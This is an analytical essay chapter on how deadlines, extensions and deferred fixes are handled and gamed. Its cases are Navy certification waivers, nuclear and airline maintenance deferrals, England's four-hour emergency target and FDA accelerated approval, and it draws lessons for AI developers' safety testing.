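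A cap also gives people a reason not to record issues, or to record them as minor if the cap weights issues by severity. The risk is smaller when outsiders make the entries, as bank examiners do, or when software counts failures. It also helps if reaching the cap stops new releases but never stops anyone from adding an issue.

For an AI developer, the hardest issues to weight would be test results that nobody can interpret. The developer could weight each one by its worst plausible explanation until somebody resolves it. A few such results might then stop a release, which would give the developer a strong incentive to investigate them, but also to dismiss them as harmless too quickly.

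## Renewal: who may extend a deadline, and how extension becomes routine

An organisation that reaches a deadline or a cap can usually ask to extend it, so the limit is only as strict as the rule for extending it. US airlines can extend many repair deadlines once without the regulator's approval. The US Navy's warships in Japan had certificates that expired, but a ship could keep sailing for months afterwards if somebody accepted a plan for managing the risk.

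### Expired certificates in the Seventh Fleet

A warship's crew must pass tests to be certified in areas such as navigation, seamanship and anti-submarine warfare. Crews of Seventh Fleet cruisers and destroyers based in Japan renewed these certificates on a 24-month cycle. If a certificate lapsed and the crew could not quickly regain it, they wrote a "risk assessment mitigation plan". According to the U.S. Navy's *Comprehensive Review of Recent Surface Force Incidents* (2017), the plan had to explain what prevented certification and the risks of sailing without it. It also had to propose a way to regain the certificate and compensating measures, such as extra supervision or borrowed specialists. The Navy intended such lapses to be rare.

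Expired warfare certificates became common among Navy crews based in Japan within about two years. Pendleton (2017), in *Navy Readiness*, gave the Senate figures from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. In January 2015, 7 percent of these crews' certificates had expired. By June 2017, 37 percent had, and more than two-thirds of those had lapsed at least five months earlier. The Navy's own review found that completed certifications fell from 93 percent in 2014 to 62 percent in 2016. It also found that nearly every ship based in Japan had at least one expired certificate, and that each of those ships had a plan in place.

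### Who approved the plans

Several officers helped approve a plan. Defense News (2017) reported that the local destroyer squadron, the fleet's trainers and commanders in the United States could keep a ship on patrol under the system. Navy officials told Congress that the commander of the Seventh Fleet eventually had to approve each waiver (Federal News Network, 2017). The Navy's review likewise found that the decision to use uncertified ships was effectively made under that commander's authority.

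The commander also had missions to fill. In other fleets, the Navy kept some separation between the people who prepared ships and the people who used them, but the review found none for the ships in Japan. Congress had contributed to this. Representative Joe Courtney pointed out at a January 2018 hearing that spending bills had barred the Navy from putting crewing, training and equipment under a single command (hearing transcript, House Armed Services Committee, *Surface Warfare*, 2019).

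The review's account of the plans includes no count of refusals. They were probably rare, given how many ships were sailing with expired certificates. Admiral Bill Moran, the Navy's second most senior officer, told Congress that requests for waivers were increasing "at an alarming rate", which suggests that captains expected to get them. Crews in Japan told the reviewers they thought their captains could not turn down a mission.

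The review concluded that the process had become "an administrative acknowledgement of the expired certifications", with no real evaluation of the risk. Captains then had to carry out their missions with whatever precautions they thought appropriate. The paperwork may have made matters worse by making ships appear always available. Several retired senior officials told Defense News that they had never heard of the programme.

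### Why renewal was almost inevitable

A stricter commander would still have had a problem, because the crews had no time to earn their certificates back. Pendleton compared the planned schedules of cruisers and destroyers based in the United States with those based in Japan:

| | Maintenance | Training | Deployment | Sustainment (kept ready between deployments) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-based | 18% | 26% | 19% | 36% |
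| Japan-based | 33% | 0% | 67% | None listed |

Crews in Japan had to train "on the margins", as Navy personnel put it, while under way or in the short gaps between voyages. Those gaps shrank as the average ship's time at sea rose from 116 days in 2015 to 162 in 2016, according to the U.S. Navy, partly because of demand for ships that could shoot down ballistic missiles. Repairs on ageing ships also took longer than planned, and the Navy cancelled 84 training events because of operational demands. Navy officials told Congress that the group that tested crews in Japan was short of staff, Federal News Network reported, so even a crew with a free week might not have found an examiner.

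The reviewers found that almost all the plans for ships based at Yokosuka attributed the lapse to too little time to train, and that almost all proposed rescheduling the training. But the new date fell in the same overfull schedule that had caused the lapse, so a ship that used a plan once was likely to need one again. Even a careful approver could have missed this pattern, because each plan, read separately, gave a known cause, a remedy and a date.

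The Navy's leaders could have changed the schedule, but they postponed that too. GAO warned in May 2015 that the ships had no dedicated training time and recommended a sustainable schedule. The Defense Department agreed and reported later that year that it had developed one. When GAO asked again in August 2017, the new schedule for the cruisers and destroyers in Japan was still under review.

Meanwhile, the ships kept completing their missions. The Navy's review concluded that these good outcomes "reinforced the rightness of trusting past decisions", much as safe landings had reassured the managers who waived the O-ring constraint before each shuttle flight. One officer, looking back on the period in Navy Times (2022), said the surface fleet "didn't fully understand how to measure cumulative risk". A cap on expired certificates, per ship or across the fleet, would at least have required someone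 to count them.

### What the lapses had to do with the collisions

On 17 June 2017 the destroyer Fitzgerald collided with a container ship off Japan, killing seven sailors. On 21 August the destroyer John S. McCain collided with a tanker near Singapore, killing ten. Both ships had many expired certificates. Fitzgerald lacked all ten of its warfare certificates and McCain six of ten, according to GAO documents described in The Maritime Executive's *USS Fitzgerald, McCain Lacked Training Certifications* (2017). The Navy objected to these findings.

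The evidence does not establish that the lapsed certificates caused the collisions. The Navy's review also covered a third collision and a grounding that year, and found that all four ships had passed their navigation certification. The immediate causes were mistakes in basic seamanship. On McCain, for example, the crew accidentally transferred the steering to another console and thought they had lost control of the rudder. Three of the sailors on the bridge were on loan from a cruiser and had not been properly trained on the differences between the two ships' equipment.

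The lapses may still have mattered indirectly. All four ships' surface warfare certificates had expired nine to 17 months earlier. The surface warfare exercises did not explicitly grade how well the bridge worked with the combat information centre, where sailors track nearby ships, but the harder ones required some teamwork between the two. Poor teamwork there contributed to all four accidents. A crew that had taken the test on time might have discovered this weakness, though it might also have passed.

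The navigation test is a reason to doubt how much end dates help. An end date makes people repeat a test, but this is of limited use if the test misses important weaknesses. Examiners who assessed Fitzgerald in February 2017 noted communication problems in most of the individual exercises but did not mention the pattern in their summary. The review criticised the certification for relying on checklists and not testing how crews avoided other ships.

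### Cancelling every plan

The Navy first gave the decision on waivers to a more senior officer. Admiral Scott Swift, commander of the Pacific Fleet, took over direct supervision of the programme in September 2017. According to Professional Mariner, Admiral John Richardson, the head of the Navy, told the Senate that the Pacific Fleet commander would now approve all waivers for expired certificates.

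In October the Navy cancelled every plan at once. The U.S. Navy's *Readiness Reform Oversight Committee* (2019) reports that inspectors then checked the staffing, training and equipment of 18 ships based in Japan, judged 15 ready for sea and sidelined the other three for more training and maintenance. A four-star fleet commander, who holds the Navy's highest peacetime rank, must now be notified when a ship operates outside the surface force's rules.

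The mass cancellation forced a new decision about every ship without anyone having to argue that a particular one was dangerous. Three of the 18 ships failed inspection, which suggests that the old plans had obscured real problems, although the inspectors looked at more than certificates. The permanent rule is weaker than it may sound, because it requires telling an admiral about an exception but not getting the admiral's permission. It does prevent a senior officer from later claiming not to have known.

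The Navy also changed the conditions that had made renewal inevitable. It increased dedicated maintenance time for the ships in Japan by 30 percent, scheduled a training period after each maintenance period, and set up a separate group there to oversee maintenance and certification. Without these changes, the ban on plans would probably have led to similar plans under another name.

It is harder to judge how well the reforms lasted. By February 2019 the Navy had carried out 91 of the 103 recommendations it had kept, but its progress report gives no new figure for expired certificates and no count of the notices sent to four-star commanders. Discouragingly, according to the report, every ship reported following a new fatigue policy, but anecdotal feedback indicated that compliance was uneven when crews were busy.

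The pressure on captains had not disappeared either. ProPublica reported that, after the collisions, an admiral told a gathering in San Diego that if officers could not accomplish the mission with the resources they had, "then we'll find someone who will". But Richardson testified to the House Armed Services Committee that officers did turn down tasks and were later promoted. Both accounts can be true, but a junior captain deciding whether to refuse a task would probably give more weight to the threat.

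### Seven more weeks at Davis-Besse

An outside regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), decided whether the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio could have an extension. In 2001 inspectors at another plant found dangerous cracks in the nozzles, the metal tubes that pass through a reactor's lid. If a nozzle broke off, cooling water would escape from the reactor. In August the NRC asked the plants most likely to have such cracks to inspect by 31 December or justify waiting longer.

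FirstEnergy, which ran Davis-Besse, wanted to wait until the refuelling shutdown at the end of March 2002. NRC staff drafted an order to close the plant by the December date, but then agreed to 16 February as a compromise. They reasoned that a few more weeks added little risk, especially since FirstEnergy had promised compensating measures, including running the reactor at a slightly lower temperature, which slows cracking.

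After the shutdown, workers found a cavity about six inches deep in the steel lid, a more serious problem than cracks. Acid in the leaking cooling water had eaten away the steel, and only a stainless steel lining less than half an inch thick still held in the reactor's high-pressure water.

The NRC's inspector general concluded in December 2002 that a wish to limit FirstEnergy's costs had strongly influenced the decision. The inspector general also found that staff had acted as if they needed absolute proof of a safety problem to order a shutdown, when they should have asked whether there was reasonable assurance of safety. The NRC's chairman, Richard Meserve, rejected the criticism and defended the staff's technical reasoning. In 2004 GAO largely agreed with the critics. It found that the NRC had no guidance for this kind of decision and had borrowed rules meant for changes to a plant's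 licence. GAO also found that the NRC's risk estimate was too low, and that even this estimate exceeded the level the agency normally accepted.

The cavity had been growing for years before the extension, and an inspection in December would have found nearly the same damage. The extension allowed about seven more weeks of operation with a badly weakened lid. The bigger failure was that the NRC relied on what FirstEnergy told it about earlier inspections. In 2006 the company's nuclear subsidiary agreed to pay $28 million in a settlement over false statements to the regulator. An independent inspection of the lid would have been much better evidence than a calculation based on the company's account, but the extension postponed it.

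### Laws that expire

Legislatures also use end dates, in sunset clauses that make a law or public agency lapse on a set day unless legislators renew it. Like any expiry date, a sunset clause puts the burden of justification on those who want to continue. The NRC's staff had acted as if that burden fell on those who wanted to stop.

Sixteen provisions of the Patriot Act, which expanded US surveillance powers after the attacks of September 2001, were due to expire at the end of 2005. After two short extensions, Congress made 14 of them permanent in 2006 and gave the other two new end dates. It renewed those two several more times, along with a related power from 2004. All three lapsed in March 2020 because the House and Senate could not agree on terms.

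Congress made most of the temporary powers permanent, and the few end dates that remained did not end any power for more than 14 years. The reviews were still useful. In 2006 Congress added safeguards and ordered the Justice Department's inspector general to audit how the FBI used some of its powers, which gave legislators evidence from outside the FBI. A count of lapsed laws would miss such changes. But one terrorism law is a poor guide to how often sunset clauses work in general.

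US states have tried setting expiry dates for agencies. Colorado passed the first such law in 1976 and about three dozen states eventually followed, but around a dozen later repealed or suspended theirs. Reviews took a lot of legislators' time, and the agencies that closed were often minor. Texas kept its system and gave it a permanent staff that examines each agency and recommends changes before the legislature votes. Such a staff seems important for a real review, because busy legislators are otherwise likely to renew agencies without much scrutiny.

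Texas also shows how an automatic lapse can backfire. In 2017 its legislature finished its regular session without renewing the state medical board, which licenses doctors. Nobody seriously wanted Texas to stop licensing doctors, but the lieutenant governor had used the renewal as leverage for unrelated bills. The governor had to call a special session to renew the board.

### Rules for granting an extension

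The Columbia board wanted NASA's waivers granted by someone with no responsibility for the schedule, and extensions should be granted the same way. Independence is not enough, though, since the NRC was outside FirstEnergy and still gave weight to the company's costs. A written standard for the decision would have made it harder for the NRC to weigh those costs, or at least made it easier for others to notice that it had.

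Each repeated request for an extension should also go to someone more senior than the last. This makes asking less comfortable, but the main reason is that the people who first approve a delay often lack the authority to fix its cause. Captains in Japan could not reduce the number of missions, but more senior commanders could, and they already turned down missions routinely. Richardson testified that for a decade the US armed forces had met only about half of regional commanders' requests for forces. The rule works less well when there are many requests, because an admiral who receives three a month can study them, but one who receives 100 will probably just sign them.

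A request for more time should include new evidence as well as a new date. The Navy could have required each ship to show that it had reserved a training period and confirmed an examiner, which most of the plans would have failed to do. Before granting a second extension, the approver should ask what has been done since the first and why the new date is more believable than the old one. If the reason for the delay is the same as last time, the problem is probably the schedule.

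AI developers could easily repeat the Navy's mistake. Suppose a company releases a model before finishing a safety test, and its testers are then too busy with the next model to complete the test. Extending the deadline by a month won't help unless the company also hires testers, delays the next model or drops other work. An executive who controls the release schedule can make those changes, but should not also decide whether the test can wait.

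A limit on the number of extensions deals with the case where every request looks reasonable. Its main drawback is that it can get in the way in a real emergency. A navy facing a possible war with North Korea, for example, may have good reasons to send out a ship with an expired certificate. Letting a very senior person openly override the limit is better than having no limit, as long as the override covers one mission and does not restart the count.

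Finally, an exception should lapse by default, with a consequence the organisation would accept. Otherwise everyone will expect a last-minute rescue like the Texas medical board's. An AI developer might find it very hard to withdraw a model millions of people use, so a threat to do so over one late test would not be very believable. Blocking the developer's next release, or switching off the capability the missing test was meant to check, would be easier to carry out.

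## Closing, relabelling and restarting: how deadlines are met on paper

An organisation that cannot get more time can still meet a deadline on paper by changing the record. Staff can close an issue without fixing it, close it and reopen it with a new date, describe it as less urgent, or never write it down. They aren't always lying, since a mechanic who resets a computer and sees the warning disappear may believe the fault is gone.

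### Closing without proof

In a federal security register, the owner of a weakness normally submits evidence of a fix, and someone marks the entry as completed. If nobody reads the evidence, a plan or a reassuring email can be enough to close the entry, much as plans for future tests helped to justify closing the O-ring problem before Challenger's last flight. The register then shows a completion date, just as it would for a real fix. Someone has to open the attachment and, ideally, retest the system to find out whether the weakness was fixed.

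The US Department of Agriculture has a sensible procedure for closing entries, described in its Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of Plan of Action and Milestones (POA&Ms) Process* (2026). Staff must verify that the fix addressed the weakness and provide evidence before closing an entry. Reviewers then check closed entries every month and reopen any with too little evidence.

The inspector general examined register data from October 2023 to May 2025 and found that agencies within the department were not recording required information such as completion dates and milestones. The chief information officer's office had no controls to make sure they did. An entry without a completion date cannot become overdue, so a count of overdue entries would miss it. The chief information officer's office blamed slow repairs on a lack of resources but had arranged no alternative measures in the meantime.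 The inspector general removed the detailed findings from the public version, so outsiders cannot tell how many entries were affected.

For the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) Office of Inspector General's *Federal Information Security Modernization Act Audit for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), the accounting firm CliftonLarsonAllen examined 24 major applications and support systems. The firm found that assessments often lacked independence because people who supported a system assessed its protections themselves. VA had an independent group for this work, but it could assess only a small portion of the systems that came up for authorization each year.

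VA replied that federal standards let it adjust assessments to the level of risk and do not require an independent check of every protection. The auditors agreed that VA could adjust for risk, but said it had given them no evidence that the independent group was choosing its work by risk.

### Restarting the clock

An airline's repair deadline ends when a mechanic signs off the repair. If the fault comes back, the airline has to decide whether the old deadline still applies.

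On PPRuNe, an online forum for aviation workers, a contributor to the thread *deferring defects* writes that if a mechanic clears a ten-day deferral on the third day and the fault returns on the next flight, the original deadline applies and seven days remain. If the aircraft makes two or more flights before the fault returns, the contributor says, most airlines allow a fresh ten days. A contributor to another thread, *MEL Intermittent faults*, reports that in the United States a single trouble-free flight is enough. These are individual workers' accounts, not official rules, but both suggest that a short period without the fault can reset the deadline.

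An airline can therefore easily keep deferring an intermittent fault for a long time. A mechanic can reset or replace a part on the ninth day of a ten-day deferral, test it on the ground and close the entry. The fault returns a few flights later, and the airline defers it again. In *Control of Deferred Items and History* (2011), another PPRuNe thread, an engineer describes ten-day items that "get closed but then come back again", such as an Airbus A320 fault that one colleague had closed after a successful ground test. Each deferral appears to have been closed on time, so the pattern is visible only when someone searches the aircraft's history for the same fault.

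Many airlines look for recurring defects. *Aircraft Maintenance Control Centre (MCC) Recurrent Defect Control*, a page from the training company Sofema Online, defines a recurring defect as one that happens three times on the same aircraft within 15 flights. The Government of Canada's *Canadian Aviation Regulations* (2019) required flight training units to detect recurring defects and label them as such. The contributor on US practice says that after a third report the FAA usually wants a "positive fix", not just another replaced computer that passes its test.

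But the 15-flight rule can miss a recurring fault if each deferral is long. An aircraft that flies four times a day makes 15 flights in less than four days. If the airline defers the fault for nine days each time, the pilots' reports will be more than nine days apart, and three of them will never fall within 15 flights. Adding up the days the same fault has been open over, say, three months would catch this.

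American Airlines deferred repairs twice in a row on the MD-83 that flew in the wrong airspace with an autopilot fault in December 2007. AviationPros reported that an FAA inspector told the airline that the first deferral was improper, but the aircraft made ten more passenger flights before the repair on 17 December. Four days later, the autopilot disconnected during a landing. The FAA said technicians did not check for the actual problem and deferred it under the wrong entry, and the aircraft made another 36 passenger flights by the end of the month. The fault turned out to be in a radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground.

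It isn't clear that the altimeter also caused the first problem, and American may have been careless rather than calculating. According to the Los Angeles Times' *FAA seeks $7 million in fines from American Airlines*, an FAA spokesman said the aircraft could have flown legally in less restricted airspace after the first fault. Even so, a second autopilot report within days of a repair was a good reason to look for the cause before deferring anything.

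Repairs that do not last are common. India's aviation regulator checked 754 aircraft from six airlines between January 2025 and early February 2026 and found recurring defects on 377 of them, according to The Independent's *Seven out of 10 Air India aircraft have recurring technical defects*. Aviation Today describes these as faults that reappeared on the same aircraft after attempts to correct them. Rates ranged from 148 of 405 aircraft at IndiGo to 137 of 166 at Air India. The regulator said that most of the issues were low-priority cabin faults, as Gajara (2026) reported in *Over 80 Per Cent Of Air India Aircraft Audited In 2025 Flagged*, so the figures may be less serious than they sound. They also do not show that any airline was restarting deadlines on purpose.

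### Calling it something else

A third way to gain time is to relabel an issue. Under FedRAMP's old limits, a cloud provider that moved a flaw from high to moderate severity gained 60 days. The change can be legitimate, for example if the provider learns that attackers cannot reach the affected machine. A cluster of downgrades just before the issues are due is more suspicious. A second person can check the downgrades by rating a sample of the issues without seeing the deadlines.

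Relabelling can also remove the compensating measures that made an exception acceptable. In February 2009 American's mechanics recorded a failed warning light on an MD-82, but the next day maintenance staff found that the failed part was the heater for the captain's pitot probe, which helps measure airspeed. AviationPros' *FAA Proposes $300,000 Civil Penalty Against American Airlines* explains that an aircraft with a broken heater could fly only by day, in good visibility and away from icing. A crew that saw only a broken light in the logbook would not have known to follow those limits. Travel Weekly's *FAA proposes to fine American $787,500* reports that in the airline's 2008 air data computer case, crews were led to believe that both computers worked.

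Staff can also merge several issues into one. Suppose a register has ten entries for servers with missing patches, some of them a year old. A manager replaces them with a single entry called "improve patching", due next summer. This might be reasonable if one project will fix all ten, but the count has fallen by nine and the old due dates are gone. A merged entry should keep the earliest due date and the highest severity of the entries it replaces, and link to each of them.

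The VA auditors handle a similar problem well. When they reword a recommendation from an earlier year, they label it a "modified repeat recommendation from prior years", so readers can see that the issue is old.

### Never writing it down

The most effective way to avoid a deadline is to leave the problem out of the register. The auditors found that some of VA's known security deficiencies had never entered its process for managing plans of action. According to eTurboNews, the FAA alleged that the US regional airline GoJet had flown several jets with broken instruments that it had not properly documented.

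Neither case shows that a deadline was the reason. Both could be ordinary bad record-keeping, and the FAA had already found a "systemic problem" in how GoJet tracked deferred maintenance. Deadlines could plausibly discourage reporting, since a new entry creates immediate work and perhaps blame. But measuring the effect would require an independent count of the issues people could have reported before and after the deadline was introduced.

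Such a count is also the best way to find missing entries. A security team can compare its register with the output of an automatic scanner, and an AI developer could compare its own with its safety test logs. Every failed test should have an entry or a written reason for not having one. The comparison would not reveal a problem that nobody had tested for.

### Four hours in the emergency department

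English hospitals provide an unusually good test of whether a deadline is still useful once people start to game it, because researchers could measure both the gaming and what happened to the patients.

From 2004, public hospitals in England had to admit, discharge or transfer 98 percent of emergency patients within four hours of arrival. The government lowered the target to 95 percent in November 2010. Managers risked being fired for poor results, according to NBER's *The Effect of Wait Time Targets in Emergency Departments*. In 2011/12, a hospital that missed the target in a given week also paid a fine of about $300 for each patient who had stayed too long, more than twice the average payment for treating a patient. Many departments had screens that warned doctors as patients approached the limit, and staff whose job was to track waiting times.

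Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, studied 24.7 million visits to 184 emergency departments between April 2011 and March 2013. They found a very large spike in departures just before the 240-minute target. A major American hospital without the target had no such spike.

The target covered the whole country, and there were no systematic data from before it, so the researchers could not compare hospitals with and without it. They instead estimated what the waits would have looked like if the limit had not mattered:

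1. They counted the patients in each ten-minute interval and set aside waits between 180 and 400 minutes, where the limit seemed to affect behaviour.
2. They fitted a smooth curve to the other waits and used it to fill the gap.
3. They compared the curve with the real numbers. There were more patients than expected just before four hours and fewer afterwards, which showed how many patients hospitals had moved ahead of the limit.

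Patients who were moved ahead of the limit left 59 minutes sooner on average. Waits fell by 21 minutes, or 8 percent, for everyone in the affected range, and by seven minutes across all patients.

The effect on deaths was harder to measure because moving patients ahead of the limit changes the mix of people who leave before four hours, so their death rate could change even if their care did not. Gruber and colleagues therefore compared the actual death rate with the rate they would expect from the new mix. Deaths within 30 days were 0.4 percentage points lower than expected, a 14 percent reduction. After a year the reduction was about 3 percent. The version published in a journal in 2023 had the same 21-minute and 14 percent estimates.

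The hospitals also gamed the target. The chance of being admitted rose by 4.6 percentage points, or about 12 percent, but patients did not spend significantly longer in hospital or have significantly more procedures. Many of the extra admissions appear to have been placeholders that stopped the clock by moving a patient to a ward. They still cost the government money, and total spending per patient over 30 days rose by about 5 percent.

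Outright falsification seems to have been rare. If staff record times honestly, the last digit of a wait should be 0 as often as 7, and the researchers estimated from these digits that staff had miscoded less than 1 percent of records. This test could miss staff who deliberately varied the false times. But 23 percent of hospitals missed the target by less than two percentage points in 2011/12, and they could have avoided fines by changing a few more records.

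The shorter waits are a more likely explanation for the lower death rate than the extra admissions. Across 36 diagnosis groups, deaths fell most where waits had fallen most. On days when wards were crowded, hospitals made fewer extra admissions, but the effect on deaths was about the same. In a summary for VoxEU, the researchers say these comparisons strongly suggest this explanation but do not prove it.

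The mortality estimate depends on the assumption that patients moved ahead of the limit were similar to those who stayed beyond it. The two groups matched on age and on arrival by ambulance. The moved patients had slightly worse medical histories, which would make the benefit look smaller than it was. The estimate also depends on the assumption that hospitals did not make quick cases wait longer to save time for patients near the limit. Several checks found no sign that they did.

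Other research gives some support. *Long delays to admission in emergency departments cause higher mortality* (Black, 2022) opposed a plan to abolish England's four-hour target, citing a study of two years of national data that linked waits well beyond four hours to more deaths among admitted patients. Australia also tried four-hour limits. Open Forum reported that a study of 16 hospitals there found less overcrowding but could not determine whether fewer patients died within 30 days.

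The English case is strong evidence that a gamed target can still be useful. The target may have worked partly because even a placeholder admission required somebody to assess the patient and make a decision. A software flaw, by contrast, can be marked as fixed without any work on the software. Anyone who sets a deadline should therefore ask what the easiest way of meeting it would achieve. For example, if an AI developer can close a finding by showing that the model now refuses one particular dangerous request, its staff may fix the response to that wording and leave the model open to a slightly different one. The easiest way to close the finding would achieve more if the model had to refuse new variations written by someone who did not work on the fix.

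The hospitals also had an independent measure of success, because the death records came from the national statistics office. An AI developer trying to prevent a rare catastrophe has no similar count, so it would struggle to tell harmless gaming from dangerous gaming.

### Checking what has been closed

The most direct protection against false closure is to have someone other than the organization responsible for fixing an issue decide when it is closed. At VA, the auditor CliftonLarsonAllen judges whether enough has been done to close a recommendation. It closed six of the previous year's 23 recommendations, kept 17 open and added two. VA rejected all 19, saying it believed many of the actions were already underway or complete. The list would probably have been shorter if VA had controlled it. This does not prove that the auditors were right, but it does show that the record can depend heavily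 on who closes issues.

The people who did the work can still propose closing an issue. For example, the NRC's information office wrote to the agency's inspector general suggesting that two of three security recommendations be closed and the third stay open. The main drawback of this arrangement is delay, as bank supervisors found when finished repairs sat waiting for review.

An organisation with thousands of entries can check a random sample of closures instead. If 10 percent of closures are false, a sample of 20 has an 88 percent chance of including at least one, since 1 − 0.9^20 is about 0.88. If 2 percent are false, the chance is only 33 percent. A small monthly sample is therefore likely to reveal frequent false closures but can easily miss a single dangerous entry, so all critical issues should be checked. The Department of Agriculture's experience shows that a register can fall into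 disorder even when written procedures require a monthly review.

Most of the evidence for tracking repeats comes from what happened without it, such as the engine fire on the American MD-80 after the same valve had been replaced six times. The GoJet case suggests that regulators should track repeats too, because some of the airline's alleged mistakes recurred barely two months after the FAA's investigation had found the airline's tracking problem.

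Finally, an organisation should publish the age of its open issues as well as their number. VA's total fell from 23 recommendations to 19, but 17 of those 19 were left over from earlier years. For closed issues, the full spread of closing times is more useful than an average or the percentage closed on time, neither of which would have revealed the spike at four hours. If a register shows a similar spike just before its deadlines, those closures are the ones to check first.

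## Approval first, evidence later: drug trials promised after approval

Since 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved some drugs on the promise of a later clinical trial, under a scheme called accelerated approval. Companies put off gathering evidence that a drug works, rather than making a repair, which makes the scheme the closest precedent for AI developers that finish safety tests after release. A trial is hard to fake because the company has to recruit patients and wait for results, whereas a hospital can stop its four-hour clock with a placeholder admission. The bigger risk is that the trial finishes years late.

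### How accelerated approval works

A company normally has to show that a drug helps patients, for example by extending their lives, before it can sell the drug in the US. If a disease is serious and existing treatments are inadequate, the FDA can instead accept an indirect measure that is "reasonably likely" to predict such a benefit. For cancer drugs, this is usually how often tumours shrink. Doctors can measure shrinkage within months, but it may take years to find out whether patients live longer. However, some drugs shrink tumours without extending patients' lives.

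In return, the company must run a confirmatory trial, usually while selling the drug, to check that the benefit is real. It agrees the timetable with the FDA. If the trial succeeds, the FDA converts the approval to a regular one. If it fails, the FDA can withdraw the approval but does not have to. Missing the deadline does not end the approval, whereas an airline that misses a repair deadline has to ground the aircraft. The drug stays on sale unless the company withdraws it or the FDA withdraws the approval.

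Accelerated approval often rests on limited evidence. In *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, Tibau, Hwang and colleagues (2025) studied 102 accelerated approvals of cancer drugs that the FDA later converted to regular approvals. The trials behind the original decisions had a median of 143 patients, and about 70 percent had no comparison group.

### How many trials are late

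*Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, a 2022 review by the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services, has the best-known count of unfinished confirmatory trials. The FDA had granted 278 accelerated approvals by the end of 2021, and 104 of them still had unfinished confirmatory trials in May 2022. Thirty-five of those 104 had at least one trial past its original completion date, and four had trials that were five to nearly 12 years late.

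Approvals with overdue trials were a third of those with unfinished trials but only one in eight of all approvals, so the record can look bad or fairly good depending on the comparison. The count also leaves out trials that finished late.

From 2018 to 2021, Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance programmes for older and poorer Americans, spent more than $18 billion on the 18 drugs with overdue trials. Some of those drugs may well work, but until the trials are finished, the companies earn the same money whether they work or not.

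Medical Economics reports that the review identified advances in the standard treatment and changes in the drug's ownership as common reasons for delay. Advances in treatment can make recruitment difficult because patients are unlikely to join a trial that might give them an outdated treatment. Researchers who studied approvals from 2012 to 2021 wrote, in a passage quoted by HCPLive, that "drug manufacturers face few consequences for delays".

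Newer figures look similar. In *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials*, Du, Zhang and Yang (2026) found that 18 of 67 US approvals still awaiting confirmation in August 2025 were past their deadlines. Their study covers only cancer drugs that the FDA approved based on trials without a comparison group, so the slightly lower share does not show an improvement.

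Tibau and colleagues also measured how long cancer drugs stay provisionally approved. Of 166 uses that the FDA provisionally approved between 1992 and 2022, 102 had regular approval by August 2024, 30 had lost their approval and 34 were still provisional. The median time was 3.1 years to regular approval and 3.8 years to withdrawal, but a quarter of the withdrawals took almost eight years or longer. The medians leave out the 34 uses that were still provisional, which may include some of the slowest cases.

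A company can also finish its trial without settling whether patients live longer. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) reports that for more than half of accelerated approvals, the FDA has accepted an indirect measure again as confirmation. Only a third of the 102 confirmed cancer uses had shown longer survival. Indirect measures are sometimes reasonable, because survival trials are slow and patients may value a delay in their cancer's growth. But relying on an indirect measure again, which is the easiest way to close this kind of deferral, can leave much of the original uncertainty in place.

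### The case for early access

Defenders of accelerated approval point out that patients can die waiting for better evidence. Naci and colleagues studied about 179,000 Medicare patients who received cancer drugs between accelerated approval and the final decision. They estimated that early access gave these patients roughly 76,000 extra years of life in total, or an average of about five months each. About 80 percent received drugs for uses that the FDA later confirmed, and 17 percent for uses that were later withdrawn.

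Three approvals, one for melanoma and two for lung cancer, accounted for 68 percent of the extra years of life, and more than half of the patients took drugs for uses with no demonstrated survival benefit. Early access cost Medicare an extra $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 per year of life gained. These estimates come from a model that extrapolated survival from published trial results instead of following individual patients.

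The record outside cancer is also fairly good. *US Food and Drug Administration Accelerated Approval Program for Nononcology Drug Indications* covers 57 uses that the FDA approved from 1992 to 2018. About three-quarters gained regular approval, and patients got the drugs roughly 4.5 years sooner. But one in five confirmatory trials failed to meet the FDA's requirements, and the only withdrawal for lack of efficacy came more than 11 years after approval.

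Companies eventually completed the follow-up work they owed after approval for nearly nine in ten drugs, according to research described in RAPS's *Study*, a July 2026 report from a society of regulatory specialists. The research covered drug approvals of all kinds.

This is a better defence of giving patients promising drugs early than of late trials, because patients would get the drugs just as early if the trials finished on time. The most useful drugs also tend to have the fastest trials. Tibau and colleagues found that drugs shown to extend survival gained regular approval in a median of 2.2 years, compared with 3.7 years for the others. A long delay is therefore some reason to doubt the drug itself.

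### Makena

Makena was a weekly hormone injection for pregnant women who had previously given birth too early. In 2011 the FDA approved it because a trial had found fewer births before 37 weeks. The trial was not designed to show whether the babies were healthier, so the drug's maker had to run a second one. By the time the second trial's results came in, the maker was AMAG.

The second trial enrolled nearly four times as many women. It found no significant effect on illness and death among newborns or on births before 35 weeks, so it did not reproduce even the original result. *Makena Withdrawal?* (Brennan, 2019) reported that Makena had by then brought in more than $1 billion.

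Pharmacy Times dates the first announcement of these results to 8 March 2019. *Presiding Officer's Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing* (Witten, 2023) describes most of what followed.

| Date | Event | Months since the results |
|---|---|---|
| 3 February 2011 | FDA approves Makena | – |
| 8 March 2019 | Company announces that the confirmatory trial failed | 0 |
| 29 October 2019 | Advisory panel votes 9–7 for withdrawal | 8 |
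| 5 October 2020 | FDA's drug centre proposes withdrawal | 19 |
| 18 August 2021 | FDA grants the company a hearing | 29 |
| 17–19 October 2022 | Hearing takes place | 43 |
| 6 April 2023 | FDA withdraws approval | 49 |

Makena was on the market for 12 years, four of them after its trial had failed.

### Why removal took four years

The FDA hesitated for the first 19 months. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) reported that members of the 2019 panel who voted for withdrawal said they had agonised over the decision, partly because no other treatment had been proven to prevent preterm birth. The seven who disagreed wanted to keep Makena on sale while the company ran another trial.

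The company also had a right to a hearing, which it requested nine days after the FDA proposed withdrawal. The FDA took ten months to grant the request and another 14 to hold the hearing. Witten, the FDA official who presided, describes disputes over documents, over the questions for the panel and over the choice of its members. Meanwhile, Covis bought AMAG, and the FDA's acting commissioner stepped aside from the case because of her earlier involvement in it. Makena stayed on sale throughout, so the company had no financial reason to hurry.

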